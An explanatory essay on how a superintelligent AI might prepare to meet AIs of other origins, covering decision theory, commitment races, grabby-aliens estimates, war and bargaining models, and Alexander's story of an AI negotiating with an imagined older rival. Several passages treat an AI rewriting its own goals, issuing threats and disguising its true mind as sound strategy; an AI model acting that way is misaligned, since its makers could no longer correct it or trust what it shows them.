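# How Advanced AIs Might Prepare to Meet AIs of Other Origins

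## What the question is and the ideas it needs

Physicists, philosophers, game theorists and novelists have asked how an advanced AI might fare when it meets an AI that another civilization built, and how it could prepare.

In a simple example of the problem, engineers on some planet finished building an AI a few years ago. It is a superintelligence, meaning that it is far more capable than its makers in almost every domain, and it now directs their technological development. The Singularity is the usual name for the period when superintelligence takes over this work from a civilization. This AI has never met another of independent origin, but it knows that the universe is old and large, and it thinks there is some chance that others exist, a few of them perhaps far older than itself. It can still rewrite itself. It could remove its ability to break promises or to give in to threats, or it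 could add to its goals some concern for what other minds want.

Which of these changes, if any, would get the AI better treatment at contact, the point at which two civilizations or their AIs can physically affect each other? And why make them early, rather than wait until the AI meets another and knows whom it is dealing with? By then, the other AI may have already decided how to treat it. If the other AI sets its policy by working out what kind of AI it will meet, a change helps only if it is made before the other AI does this, or if the other AI would foresee it. Much of the dispute in this literature is about whether the other AI would foresee a later change.

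An AI self-modifies when it deliberately changes its own goals, decision rule or code. An agent makes a commitment when it restricts its own later choices in a way it cannot undo. People find commitments hard to make because they can usually change their minds. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, points out that an AI could alter its code to bind itself far more drastically than a person can.

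### Three meanings of "first"

Writers on the subject often credit an advantage to whoever is "first", and the word covers at least three different things.

"Older" can mean first in clock time. In this sense, an AI that starts running a million years before another is the older of the two, whatever happens afterwards.

It can mean the strongest at contact. Here that is the younger AI, which developed among richer star systems and reaches the border with ten times the energy and hardware of the older one.

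It can also mean logically first. The younger AI has irrevocably committed itself to refusing any division of the border region that gives it less than half. The older AI works this out before it fixes its own demands, so it has to plan around the refusal.

An agent is logically first, then, when the other side's reasoning takes that agent's commitment as given. Kokotajlo is explicit that this doesn't essentially depend on which agent commits earlier in time. On his account, each agent learns about the others along its own subjective timeline, and an agent that cares only about consequences will adapt to whatever commitments it has learned of by the time it chooses. An older AI is plausibly stronger, since it has had more time to grow, but the effect of age on logical order is much less clear. An old and well-informed AI may have learned of its rivals' commitments before making any of its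 own, in which case that knowledge puts it at a disadvantage.

### Influence without a signal

In ordinary, causal influence, one agent affects another by sending something, such as a message, a probe or a weapon. Acausal influence is the claimed dependence of one agent's choice on another's through prediction, simulation or similarity, with no signal between them. Many decision theorists think there is no such influence, or none that a rational agent should act on.

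An AI that has never detected its neighbor can still try to predict how it would respond to an offer or a threat by reasoning about what sorts of AI civilizations tend to build. With enough computing power, it might also simulate the neighbor's decision procedure, or many candidate procedures. Resemblance doesn't require either AI to model the other's decision, because two AIs that reason in the same way will reach the same conclusion when they face the same problem. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) distinguishes the two cases by noting that twins use similar decision functions, whereas a predictor takes the agent's decision function as an input to its own, which may be quite different. Prediction can therefore make an alien AI's choices correspond to its neighbor's even if the two don't think alike.

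*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) defines two systems as "subjunctively depending" on a function when both compute it. For example, two working calculators both display 7336 when someone enters 6288 + 1048, even if they are on opposite sides of the universe and humans built one and aliens the other. Anyone who reads one display can therefore infer the other. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish this from coincidence: if a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, choosing a green one in Paris would not have changed the color of the one in Tokyo. They add that two species could independently develop and adopt the same decision theory.

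Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against a psychological twin in another room. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. Whatever the twin does, defecting brings an extra $1,000, so an agent who considers only what its act causes will defect. Its twin will too, and each will get $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares would have the agent recognize that both players are following the same reasoning, so if it leads to cooperation, both get $1,000,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* argues against this view. Cooperating is good evidence that the twin cooperates but does not cause it to, and a good decision aims at good results rather than evidence of them. Evidential cooperation in large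 worlds (ECL) is the proposal that an agent should promote distant agents' values because its choice is evidence that similar agents choose likewise. ECL depends on rejecting the encyclopedia's argument.

Nobody disputes that distant systems, such as two calculators, can give matching outputs without contact. Using that match to make a decision is harder, because the agent has to treat the other system's output as something that would have been different had the agent decided otherwise. If the agent's decision is the output of a fixed mathematical function, it must ask what would follow if that function gave a result that it does not in fact give. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that no satisfactory account of such reasoning exists, and they call this the main drawback of their theory relative to causal decision theory. They think the difficulty is technical, and note that people manage well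 enough when they notice that someone is predicting them. But an AI reasoning about an alien mind would have to judge which parts of a system it has never seen depend on its own decision function, and human practice offers little guidance on that.

### Newcomb's problem

The standard test case for these ideas is a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb. Yudkowsky and Soares's version runs as follows.

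1. A predictor, right 99% of the time so far, forms a view of what the agent will do.
2. She puts $1,000 in a transparent box. She puts $1,000,000 in an opaque box if she predicts that the agent will take only the opaque box, and otherwise leaves it empty.
3. She goes away.
4. The agent takes either the opaque box alone or both boxes.

Causal decision theory evaluates an act only by its effects, and the choice can't affect whether the money is already in the opaque box. If p is the probability that the box is full, taking only that box is worth $1,000,000 × p, and taking both is worth $1,000,000 × p + $1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more for every value of p, so the theory recommends it.

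In evidential decision theory, an agent values an act by the outcome it should expect given that it performs the act. Taking one box is strong evidence that the predictor foresaw it, so its expected value is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. The expected value of taking both is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so an agent following the theory takes one box. With these payoffs, one box has the higher expected value whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. This low threshold matters for AIs that could only guess at what each other would do.

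The encyclopedia entry *Newcomb's problem* reports a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which 39.0% chose both boxes and 31.2% chose one. The obvious argument for taking one box is that people who do so end up rich. Defenders of taking both answer that the setup rewards irrational people. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critical discussion of Yudkowsky and Soares, illustrates this with a variant in which both boxes are transparent: the agent can see the million, and taking both boxes guarantees $1,000 more than taking one, yet almost everyone who gets the million irrationally leaves the $1,000 behind.

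The two camps come close to agreeing about how to prepare, and this is more useful to an AI that has yet to meet anyone. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, causal decision theorists can accept that a rational person who expects Newcomb's problem should cultivate a disposition to take one box, because the disposition exists before the prediction and causes it. They still consider the act of taking one box irrational when the time comes. The case for preparing therefore does not need acausal influence, provided that the preparation comes early enough and the predictor can detect it.

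The theories differ on the limits of this concession. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that an agent following causal decision theory would, if it could, modify itself to stop using that theory in future dilemmas but keep using it in any Newcomb-like problem already under way. Suppose the predictor is an older AI that will share territory with a newcomer if it forecasts that the newcomer will keep its word. If the older AI will make its forecast by inspecting the newcomer, the newcomer has a causal reason to make itself reliable now. If the older AI made its forecast long ago, from general reasoning about what AIs are like, then under causal decision theory the newcomer can't improve that forecast by becoming reliable. Only someone who accepts acausal influence thinks the newcomer's choice still bears on it.

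### Parfit's hitchhiker

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a man whose car breaks down at midnight in a desert. The only other driver stops, and the man offers her a large reward for a ride home, payable on arrival because he has no money with him. He cannot lie convincingly because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. He is also what Parfit calls "never self-denying", meaning that he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Once he is home, paying would be worse for him, so he knows that he would break his promise. The driver can see this too, and she leaves him there for the night.

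Parfit thinks the man cannot simply decide, in the desert, to keep the promise. The man knows he will break it when he gets home, and he cannot decide to do something that he knows he will not do. He would have to become a different sort of person, one disposed to keep promises even when doing so is worse for him.

Later versions have higher stakes. In the one that Yudkowsky and Soares use, the ride costs $1,000, being left behind means death and counts as a loss of $1,000,000, and the driver detects lies with 99% accuracy. A traveller who would pay has an expected loss of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990. One who would not pay has an expected loss of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. The traveller who would pay still has the lower expected loss even if the driver is much less accurate. *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, a reference article on the problem, says that a driver who is fairly good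 at reading faces would be enough.

Causal decision theory recommends refusing to pay, because the traveller is already safe in town and paying would cost him $1,000 and gain him nothing. Evidential decision theory also recommends refusing this time, because the traveller already knows he was rescued, so paying is no longer evidence of rescue. A traveller who follows either theory and can foresee that he will refuse to pay stays in the desert.

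Updateless decision theory handles the case by moving the choice back to before the agent learned where it stands. Wei Dai proposed the idea on the forum LessWrong, and it was framed from the start as a question about machines. Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, asks the reader to take the place of an AI's decision algorithm, with access to its own source code and to a string of memories and sensory data, and to ask what follows if that code returns one output and not another. The consequences include what happens in every program that calls the code, and in every program that contains something logically equivalent to it. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes out a later version of the procedure. Before it looks at any input, the agent considers every possible policy f, a policy being a complete mapping from inputs to outputs, and computes

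EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E),

where the sum runs over possible histories E of the world, U(E) is the value of a history, and M(f, E) is the weight the agent gives to that history if it implements f. It picks the policy with the highest total. When an input arrives, it looks up what that policy prescribes and does it.

The hitchhiker can choose between two policies, "pay on reaching town" and "keep the money", with expected losses of $10,990 and $990,000 respectively. An updateless agent picks the first, so it pays even though it is already safe by then. In Newcomb's problem, it takes one box. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests a more everyday description, that the agent is cooperating with its past self, which yields the same recommendations. Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares defend, is closely related and gives the same answers in both cases.

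A third example is counterfactual mugging, in which a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, she pays the agent $10,000, but only if she predicts that it would have handed over the $100 on heads. In Dai's version the agent starts with $100, so with a perfect predictor a policy of paying leaves it with $5,050 on average, while a policy of refusing leaves it with $100. When the coin lands heads, the updateless agent pays, even though it knows it won't receive the $10,000. According to the LessWrong wiki's entry *Updateless Decision Theory*, agents of the other two kinds refuse at this point, although they would have seen the value of agreeing if asked beforehand. This inconsistency over time gives an AI a motive to modify itself, which the entry calls inherently risky.

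| Decision theory | Newcomb's problem | Parfit's hitchhiker, once in town | Counterfactual mugging, after heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Takes both boxes | Refuses to pay | Refuses to pay |
| Evidential | Takes one box | Refuses to pay | Refuses to pay |
| Updateless | Takes one box | Pays | Pays |

Parfit draws a more conservative lesson from the desert case. He thinks it can be rational to make oneself into someone who acts irrationally. In his example, an armed robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless he opens the safe, and the man swallows a drug that makes him temporarily mad. Taking the drug is rational because threats no longer work on him, but what he does under its influence is still irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares hold instead that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is also rational to act as though one were bound. An AI that can rewrite itself before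 others predict its behavior has little need to settle this disagreement, since either view gives it reason to become an AI that pays. The disagreement matters when the AI first considers the question after someone else has already predicted what it will do.

The whole argument also depends on whether others can tell, by inspection or inference, that an AI's changes to itself are real, because the changes improve its treatment only to that extent. Parfit notes that it may be even better to appear trustworthy while remaining self-interested, and that the case for real trustworthiness relies on the assumption that nobody can deceive anybody. A superintelligence might be very good at reading other minds and just as good at disguising its own.

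### Chicken, and what a commitment does in it

In both puzzles the agent gains by making itself reliable. An agent can also use commitment to coerce others. The usual example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers, A and B, head straight at each other and each can swerve or keep going. The payoffs below are illustrative, with A's first in each cell.

| | B swerves | B drives straight |
|---|---|---|
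| A swerves | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| A drives straight | +1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Each driver's best choice depends on what the other does. Driving straight is better if the other driver swerves (+1 rather than 0), and swerving is better if the other drives straight (−1 rather than −10). Each would like to be the one who keeps going, but would much rather lose face than crash.

Suppose that A pulls off the steering wheel and throws it out of the window where B can see. A can no longer swerve, so B must choose between swerving for −1 and crashing for −10. B swerves, and A gets +1. A has gained by destroying one of its own options. This works only if B knows about it, since a wheel thrown out in secret gives B no reason to swerve. It must also be irreversible, because if B suspects that A has a spare wheel, B may keep going and wait for A to use it. An AI could do the equivalent by deleting the part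 of its code that can make concessions.

If B has thrown out the steering wheel too, both get −10, because neither can back down even after learning of the other's commitment. The forum post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* describes the same outcome for two sides that each commit to a severe threat before looking at what the other has done. Both carry out their threats and destroy each other.

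Whether A should commit without looking depends on how likely it is that B has already committed. Suppose that probability is q, that an uncommitted B will swerve on seeing A's commitment, and that both will swerve if neither commits. Committing without looking is then worth (1 − q) × 1 − q × 10 to A. Looking first, and swerving if B has committed, is worth −q. Committing is better only when q is below one in ten. If A loses 1,000 in a crash instead of 10, the threshold drops to one in a thousand. By this calculation, two AIs that could wreck each other's civilizations would have strong reason to look before committing. But the calculation leaves out the chance that B commits while A is looking, which drives what Kokotajlo calls a commitment race.

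Chicken also assumes that the drivers can see each other. If two AIs have never exchanged a signal, one AI's commitment can influence the other only if the other can predict it. An AI that hoped to win by committing before contact would therefore rely on the same disputed link between choice and prediction as an agent who takes one box from a predictor it has never met.

### What kind of evidence there is

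No one has observed a meeting between AIs of independent origin, or found an AI that another civilization built. The literature therefore consists of mathematical models, proofs, thought experiments and fiction, and much of it appeared on internet forums. A proof can show that cooperation follows if, say, two programs can read each other's code, but it leaves open whether alien AIs would ever allow that. A model of expanding civilizations is only as good as the guesses it uses for how often they arise and how fast they spread. Thought experiments such as Newcomb's problem test whether a principle gives acceptable answers, but professional philosophers disagree about which answers are acceptable. Fiction can fill in details that a model would leave out, but the writer decides how the meeting ends. Some writers acknowledge that their work is tentative. Kokotajlo labels his own post "strong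 claims vaguely stated and weakly held".

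## Two expanding civilizations meet: does the older one win?

The value of a head start depends on how long both civilizations have been expanding when they meet. A million-year lead matters far more if they meet after two million years than after a billion. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) estimates when such meetings happen, using a model of "grabby" civilizations. A grabby civilization spreads in all directions at a constant speed, visibly changes the space it takes over, prevents newcomers like us from arising there, and lasts until another one displaces it.

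The model is the same whether biological beings or machines do the expanding. Olson (2016) points out in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* that even if alien species did not want to expand, a superintelligence carelessly built by one of them might expand anyway, because extra resources help with almost any goal.

### The grabby aliens model

The model has three parameters: a power n, a timescale and a speed.

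The power comes from the idea that evolution had to get through several very unlikely "hard steps" to turn dead matter into a technological species. If there are n such steps, the chance of completing them all within a time T rises as Tⁿ. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long has 64 times the chance. Hanson and colleagues estimate n from Earth's history. If e hard steps have happened here, each step and the time left after the last one should take up, on average, 1/(e + 1) of the habitable period of about 5.4 billion years. Life appeared about 0.4 billion years after Earth became habitable, which gives e = 12.5. About 1.1 billion years remain before Earth becomes uninhabitable for complex life, which gives e = 3.9. After some corrections, they use n = 6 as a middle value and 3 to 12 as the plausible range.

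The timescale sets how often grabby civilizations arise, and humanity is the only data point for estimating it. Hanson and colleagues assume that humanity has some chance of becoming grabby within about ten million years, and that our place and date are typical of those where grabby civilizations begin. They can then treat today's date, 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, as one random draw from the distribution of origin dates.

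Hanson and colleagues infer that grabby civilizations expand at more than half the speed of light from the fact that we see none. On average, by the time a new grabby civilization begins, others already hold a third to a half of the universe. If those others expanded slowly, we should see some of their territories, and most would look much larger than the full moon. If they expand at nearly the speed of light, their frontier arrives soon after the first light from it, so few observers see one before it arrives.

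With these estimates, our descendants would meet another grabby civilization in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. With half lightspeed and n = 6, the middle half of the waiting times runs from 0.49 to 2.2 billion years. With three-quarters of lightspeed and n = 12, it runs from 0.19 to 0.88 billion years. Each civilization ends up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies if it keeps what it holds at contact. Hanson and colleagues don't model whether it does, and say only that neighbors might fight or keep a peaceful border.

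### Doubts about the estimates

The evidence that grabby civilizations exist is indirect. If planets around long-lived stars are habitable, the hard-steps model predicts that nearly all advanced life will appear long after today, which would make humanity oddly early. Grabby civilizations would explain this, because once they have filled the universe, no empty space is left for new civilizations to arise in.

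Tristan Cook rebuilt the argument as a larger statistical model in *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2022). He found that the answer depends on how we reason from our own existence. Under the self-indication assumption, which favors hypotheses on which more observers like us exist, other grabby civilizations in our future are almost certain. The self-sampling assumption favors hypotheses on which we are typical of the observers who exist. Cook thinks Hanson and colleagues implicitly rely on it, but in his model it gives about 85% confidence that there are no grabby civilizations in the region we could ever affect. That result reverses if we are certain that planets around stars that outlive the Sun can support advanced life. Hanson replied, and Cook conceded in the forum discussion of the model that his starting assumptions about the number of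 hard steps had been naive. He still found only a weak deadline effect.

Lorec objects in *Re Hanson's Grabby Aliens* that if the expanding civilizations are full of conscious beings, the deadline does not explain why any particular observer lives this early. Most observers would then live later, inside those civilizations.

*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) proposed an alternative in which there are no hard steps. On one account of this kind, complex life came late because reshaping a planet's environment takes a long time, not because any step was improbable. Later that year, *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* defended the hard-steps model, partly on the grounds that it gives the simplest explanation of why we see no one else.

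*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) avoids the dispute by leaving out hard steps. Its model needs only the rate at which galaxies produce self-spreading technology, how fast it spreads, and the earliest date it could begin. If it spread at a tenth of lightspeed and could begin 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, it would have filled half the universe by now had it arisen more than about once per million galaxies. Near lightspeed, once per billion galaxies would be enough. So the universe is easy to fill even without Hanson's power law, but such technology must arise very rarely if an unfilled region like ours is typical.

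The speed estimate is more fragile, because it assumes that we would notice an alien territory. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) disputes this, arguing that machine civilizations could expand inconspicuously. Hanson and colleagues accept that if alien territories look only subtly different, we cannot infer their speed of expansion from the empty sky. In their model, the speed does not affect the time until contact, because halving it also halves the average distance between civilizations. If an AI preparing for contact does have neighbors, both sides will probably have been expanding for hundreds of millions of years when they meet.

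### What a head start buys

Suppose two AIs expand from their home planets as spheres, both at speed v. An AI of age t has a sphere of radius vt and volume (4/3)πv³t³. If matter is evenly spread, its resources grow as the cube of its age. Suppose also that its chance of winning a war is its share of the two sides' combined resources. Against an AI of age u, the common factors cancel and the chance is

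P = t³ / (t³ + u³).

The reasoning comes from a forum post, *Mitigating the damage from unaligned ASI by cooperating with aliens*, which proposes that humanity announce in advance that it will fight misaligned AIs (AIs whose goals conflict with those their makers intended). Its author is unsure that a side's odds of winning are proportional to its resources, and assumes this only to get a numerical estimate.

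If one AI is twice as old as the other, it has eight times the resources and wins with probability 8/9, or about 89%. If the older AI started only a million years earlier and they meet when the younger is 500 million years old, the older one wins with probability 50.15%. For a small lead, the older AI's probability of winning exceeds 1/2 by about three-quarters of the ratio of its lead to the younger AI's age, so only long leads matter. To have a 60% chance against a 500-million-year-old rival, an AI would need a lead of about 72 million years.

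Leads that long may be common. In Hanson's half-lightspeed scenario, the middle half of grabby civilizations have start dates spanning six billion years, longer than most of them wait to meet a neighbor. If that scenario is right, two AIs that meet will often differ in age by a large factor.

Two AIs that believed the cube law might use it to set the terms of a deal, as well as to estimate their odds in a war. For example, they might use the ratio to set the weights in a values handshake, an agreement that both will adopt a weighted combination of their goals.

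### Speed, expanding space and distance from the border

An AI that expands at 0.8 times lightspeed for 500 million years holds as much space as one that expands at half lightspeed for 800 million. In the million-year example, the younger AI needs to be only 0.2% faster to cancel the older one's lead. *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020) gives a reason to expect very similar speeds. Travel between galaxies takes far longer than any other step, so expansion speed depends mainly on spacecraft speed, and every ambitious civilization should reach much the same practical limit. But very similar speeds may still differ by more than 0.2%, so the cube law is a poor guide when two civilizations started at nearly the same time, even if it works when one started much earlier.

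The formula also assumes that space is static. Space is actually expanding, so galaxies were closer together in the past and a ship that set out earlier passed more of them per year. This helps the older AI a little. With Olson's cosmological figures, an AI that began expanding two billion years ago would now hold about nine times the volume of one that began a billion years ago, instead of eight.

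The expansion of the universe also limits what any civilization can ever reach, and a head start can be decisive even without fighting. Olson assumes that whoever arrives first in a galaxy owns it and that neighbors neither share nor fight. The border then curves around the younger civilization, because the older one has already covered part of the distance between them. In his main case, a young civilization about to expand sees another just starting to expand. If they are 3 billion light-years apart, the older one has by now been expanding for about 2.7 billion years. Olson's formula gives the following results for the younger one.

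| Speed of both civilizations (fraction of lightspeed) | Younger one's final territory, as a share of what it would have had alone |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 55% |
| 0.6 | 27% |
| 0.9 | 6% |

Beyond a certain speed, faster expansion by both civilizations leaves the latecomer with less territory. It ends up with about a fifth less, in absolute terms, at 0.9 of the speed of light than at 0.6, because the older civilization gets much closer before its light reaches the latecomer. If the latecomer has two such neighbors, equally distant and 90 degrees apart in the sky, any speed above about 0.76 of the speed of light leaves it enclosed on every side.

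The cube law's weakest assumption is that an AI can fight with everything it owns. If its frontier moves as fast as its ships can travel, nothing sent from the interior can catch up until the frontier stops. When two such frontiers collide, each side at first has only what traveled with the frontier or what it found nearby. Reinforcements then arrive from farther and farther back.

Suppose two AIs are 1 billion and 500 million years old, both move at half lightspeed, space is static, and no resources are lost along the way. The table shows how the older AI's odds change if we count only the resources that can reach the point of contact.

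| Time since contact | Older AI's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 40 million years | 50.4% |
| 500 million years | 56.5% |
| 1 billion years | 71.4% |
| 2 billion years | 88.9% |

The older AI gets its full 8/9 only in a war that lasts two billion years. In a short war over the border, the two are almost equal, since each draws on about half of a small sphere around the point of contact. An older AI could do better if it learned to build faster ships after its frontier set out, or if it had kept forces in reserve for a meeting. A younger one that happened to reach the border through a rich cluster of galaxies could do better than its age suggests.

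The rule that converts resources into odds is also a guess. If the odds depended on the square of resources, the AI that was twice as old and could draw on its whole territory would win 64 times out of 65. If one surprise strike could settle the war, resources might hardly matter.

### Attack and defense between galaxies

In 2026, 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization that also publishes long interviews, considered a war between two civilizations that each control a galaxy and have no useful technology left to invent. It asked whether the attacker or the defender has the advantage. If the defender does, attacking won't be worthwhile, and the universe could settle into a patchwork of civilizations that mostly leave each other alone.

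Beren Millidge has argued that defense usually wins. *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes his case against invasion fleets. A fleet can use its home galaxy's infrastructure to accelerate, but it can't expect help slowing down at its destination. It has to carry its own braking fuel, and the home galaxy has to accelerate that fuel too. By the rocket equation, a ship with a perfect engine that emits pure light must arrive with 4.4 times its final mass to stop from 0.9 times lightspeed. If its exhaust leaves at a tenth of lightspeed, it needs about 2.5 million times its final mass.

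A projectile meant only to smash into its target doesn't need to slow down, so destroying a distant planet may take far fewer resources than capturing it. Such weapons give little warning. If an attacker 2.5 million light-years away, about the distance to the Andromeda galaxy, fires at 0.99 times lightspeed, the light from the launch arrives 25,000 years before the projectile. At 0.9999 times lightspeed, the warning is only 250 years. A defender can respond by scattering its industry so widely that no single strike matters much.

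The physics is unsettled. An anonymous critique, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, claims to find an error of ten orders of magnitude in Millidge's treatment of optics, but says his main conclusion may survive. These arguments also extrapolate from current human physics, and an AI half a billion years old may know more.

The balance between attack and defense matters even if no war happens, because it determines what each side can expect if talks fail. In the mathematician John Nash's standard method for predicting a bargain, each side gets what it would have had without a deal, plus half of whatever the deal saves. Suppose the older AI has 8/9 of the combined resources and would win a war with probability 8/9. If war destroys a fraction d of the total and the winner takes the rest, the younger AI's share of the settlement is (1/9)(1 − d) + d/2.

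| Fraction of all resources a war would destroy | Older AI's share | Younger AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 11% |
| One third | 76% | 24% |
| Two thirds | 63% | 37% |
| All | 50% | 50% |

When destruction is easy, the bargain therefore moves towards an even split, however unequal the two sides are. If either side can ruin everything, both would be left with nothing if talks failed, so the larger side has no advantage. Strong defense has the opposite effect. If neither side can take or damage what the other holds, each keeps its own if talks fail, and the older AI's share stays at 8/9.

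The younger AI does worst if the older one can seize its territory intact and without losses. It would then have nothing without a deal, and a deal would save no resources for the two to split, so it gets nothing. If the younger AI can destroy its own resources before the older one takes them, the older AI gains from a deal, and the younger one gets half of what it would otherwise have destroyed, or about 6% of the total. The threat is fairly believable because the younger AI would destroy only what it was about to lose.

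The even split in the last row of the table is harder to rely on. The younger AI would lose the ninth it already holds if it destroyed everything, so the older one may doubt the threat. As in Chicken, the threat may work only if the younger AI has visibly bound itself to carry it out. It may also be physically impossible to threaten every part of a civilization that spans millions of galaxies. If weapons can ruin only the region near the border, they give the weaker side a claim to only half of that region.

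Cook models a harsher meeting in which every grabby civilization fights for the whole region. Each wins with probability proportional to its volume, and the winner gets only the territory it could have reached alone. War is a net loss in this model, so if it is likely enough, someone who wants to maximize total welfare gives less weight to futures with neighbors in their decisions. Cook calls the case contrived, and it leaves out bargaining.

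### What a year of delay costs

If territory goes to whoever arrives first, a civilization loses some of it every year it waits. Cook calculates that if humanity expands at half lightspeed, starting 100 years later loses about 0.0000019% of the volume it could reach. Olson's figures give nearly the same answer. A civilization that starts today at lightspeed can reach galaxies that are now up to 16.7 billion light-years away, and a slower one can reach a proportionally smaller distance. At any speed, waiting a year cuts the radius by one part in 16.7 billion and the volume by three times as much, about one part in 5.6 billion.

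The loss is larger in absolute terms. Hanson counts about five billion galaxies within reach at half lightspeed, most of them far smaller than the Milky Way, so each year of delay puts roughly one more out of reach. Cook also cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that delay loses at least 10¹⁴ potential human lives per second, mainly because stars burn out unused. But Cook notes that a century's delay may lose nothing useful, since galaxies come in clusters and the outermost sliver of reachable space may be empty.

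Neither figure is a good reason to hurry. A century of extra care is worthwhile if it reduces the risk of losing the whole future by more than about two in a hundred million. Even a million years of delay would lose only about 0.02% of the reachable volume. Competition doesn't change this conclusion much. Against a rival that is 500 million years old at contact, a century's delay lowers the chance of winning under the cube law by about 0.000015 percentage points. Delay causes a large loss only when it lasts for a substantial fraction of the time until contact.

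An AI also doesn't have to finish preparing before it launches its first ships. If its frontier moves at half lightspeed, a signal sent a century after launch catches up 200 years after launch. At 99% of lightspeed, it catches up after 10,000 years, which is still short compared with a wait of hundreds of millions of years. The AI could expand now, work out its commitments later and send them to its frontier long before it meets anyone. It has no physical reason to hurry those commitments, but a neighbor may already be predicting them.

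## A new AI bargains with an older one it only imagines

An AI that has never detected another AI could still try to work out what deal the two would strike. The blogger Scott Alexander based his short story *The Demiurge's Older Brother* on this idea. He wrote it around 2012 and reposted it in 2017. Readers have taken its argument seriously enough to criticize it.

About 2.3 billion years ago, an AI named 9-tsiak wakes up near the center of a galaxy with the goal of maximizing a quantity called A. Within milliseconds it concludes that it is almost certainly not the first superintelligence in a universe this old. An older one would have more resources and different goals, and would probably destroy it. 9-tsiak could not win a war, but in a few thousand years it could build weapons that would do great damage to an attacker, and then negotiate the terms of its surrender. It sees no reason to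 wait, so it simulates the rival it fears most and opens the negotiation with a threat.

The simulated rival, Older Brother, replies that it is scared too. It is the oldest AI by assumption, but it couldn't know that when it woke up, so it also began by negotiating its surrender. It asks 9-tsiak to imagine two star systems a thousand light-years apart, whose civilizations are at about the same stage. Each sees the other as it was a thousand years ago, so an AI that wakes in one system can't tell whether the other already has an AI. Both AIs would gain if each promised to protect the other's values if it turned out to be the stronger one. By the end of the conversation, 9-tsiak has accepted three commitments.

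1. It will share with every AI that has made the same commitment, either through a values handshake or by leaving the weaker AI its own territory. This rests on neither side knowing which is stronger, and on other AIs having reasoned the same way.
2. It will spare biological civilizations that might one day build an AI. Older Brother threatens to destroy any AI that would not have spared its own makers. This rests on the claim that an AI's decisions can affect whether it ever exists, which Alexander defends by appeal to Parfit's hitchhiker.
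3. It will hide from those civilizations, sending no signals or probes and concealing its engineering. This rests on the second commitment, and on the assumption that a glimpse of alien technology could change a civilization's values and therefore the AI it builds.

The last two commitments are Alexander's answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens in such a large, old universe. The story ends in 2114, when an AI that humans built sixty years earlier claims responsibility for the empty sky throughout Earth's history.

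### What the simulation contributes

9-tsiak expects to meet other AIs, so its simulation is mainly a forecast of how they will behave when they meet it. If it thinks some older AIs can check which newcomers have made the first commitment and reward those that have, it has an ordinary causal reason to make that commitment. Those older AIs would have had the same reason when they were young. The commitment could spread this way without any acausal influence, as long as enough AIs expect it to.

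The simulation is meant to justify that expectation, but it may not. A reader of the story, rahien.din, objected that 9-tsiak might only be rediscovering ideas from its own programming, since it built the rival that agrees with it. Another reader, Naclador, asked how a simulation run two billion years ago could match an AI that humans build around 2050. Seth answered that the simulation only has to represent a general class of rational AIs. That answer works if most advanced AIs reason alike about bargaining, which nobody has shown.

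The story also exaggerates the danger of a rival that is only a few days older, which 9-tsiak believes would be invincible. Under the cube law, a three-day lead over an AI that has been expanding for a thousand years raises the older one's chance of winning from 50% to about 50.0006%. A short lead might be decisive while both AIs are still improving their own software. But a reader named Jules suggested that this phase would be brief compared with travel between stars, and that location would matter more than age afterward. 9-tsiak therefore has less reason to surrender and more reason to make a deal, because neither AI can tell in advance which will be stronger.

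### When a guaranteed share beats a gamble

Suppose each of two AIs has a 50% chance of being the stronger one, and without a deal the stronger one takes everything. If an AI's utility is linear in resources, meaning that twice as much is twice as good, the gamble is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to it. A deal that guarantees it half is also worth 0.5, so it is indifferent between the deal and the gamble.

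If its utility is the square root of its share, the gamble is still worth 0.5, but a guaranteed half is worth √0.5, or about 0.71. This AI would accept any guaranteed share above a quarter.

The reader aphyer pointed out that Alexander implicitly assumes the second kind of AI. A linear paperclip maximizer would prefer a 50.001% chance of a universe full of paperclips to a guarantee of half as many. *Risk-Averse AIs*, from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, raises the same difficulty for getting AIs to cooperate with people. It recommends training AIs to value additional resources less the more they have. Such an AI might choose a certain $40 over an even chance of $100. It would also find it easier to make a deal with an alien AI, though the alien AI's makers may not have trained it this way.

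But aphyer's objection assumes that war destroys nothing. If war destroys even a tenth of the resources, a 50% chance of winning the rest is worth only 45% of the original total to an AI that values resources linearly, so that AI too prefers the guaranteed half.

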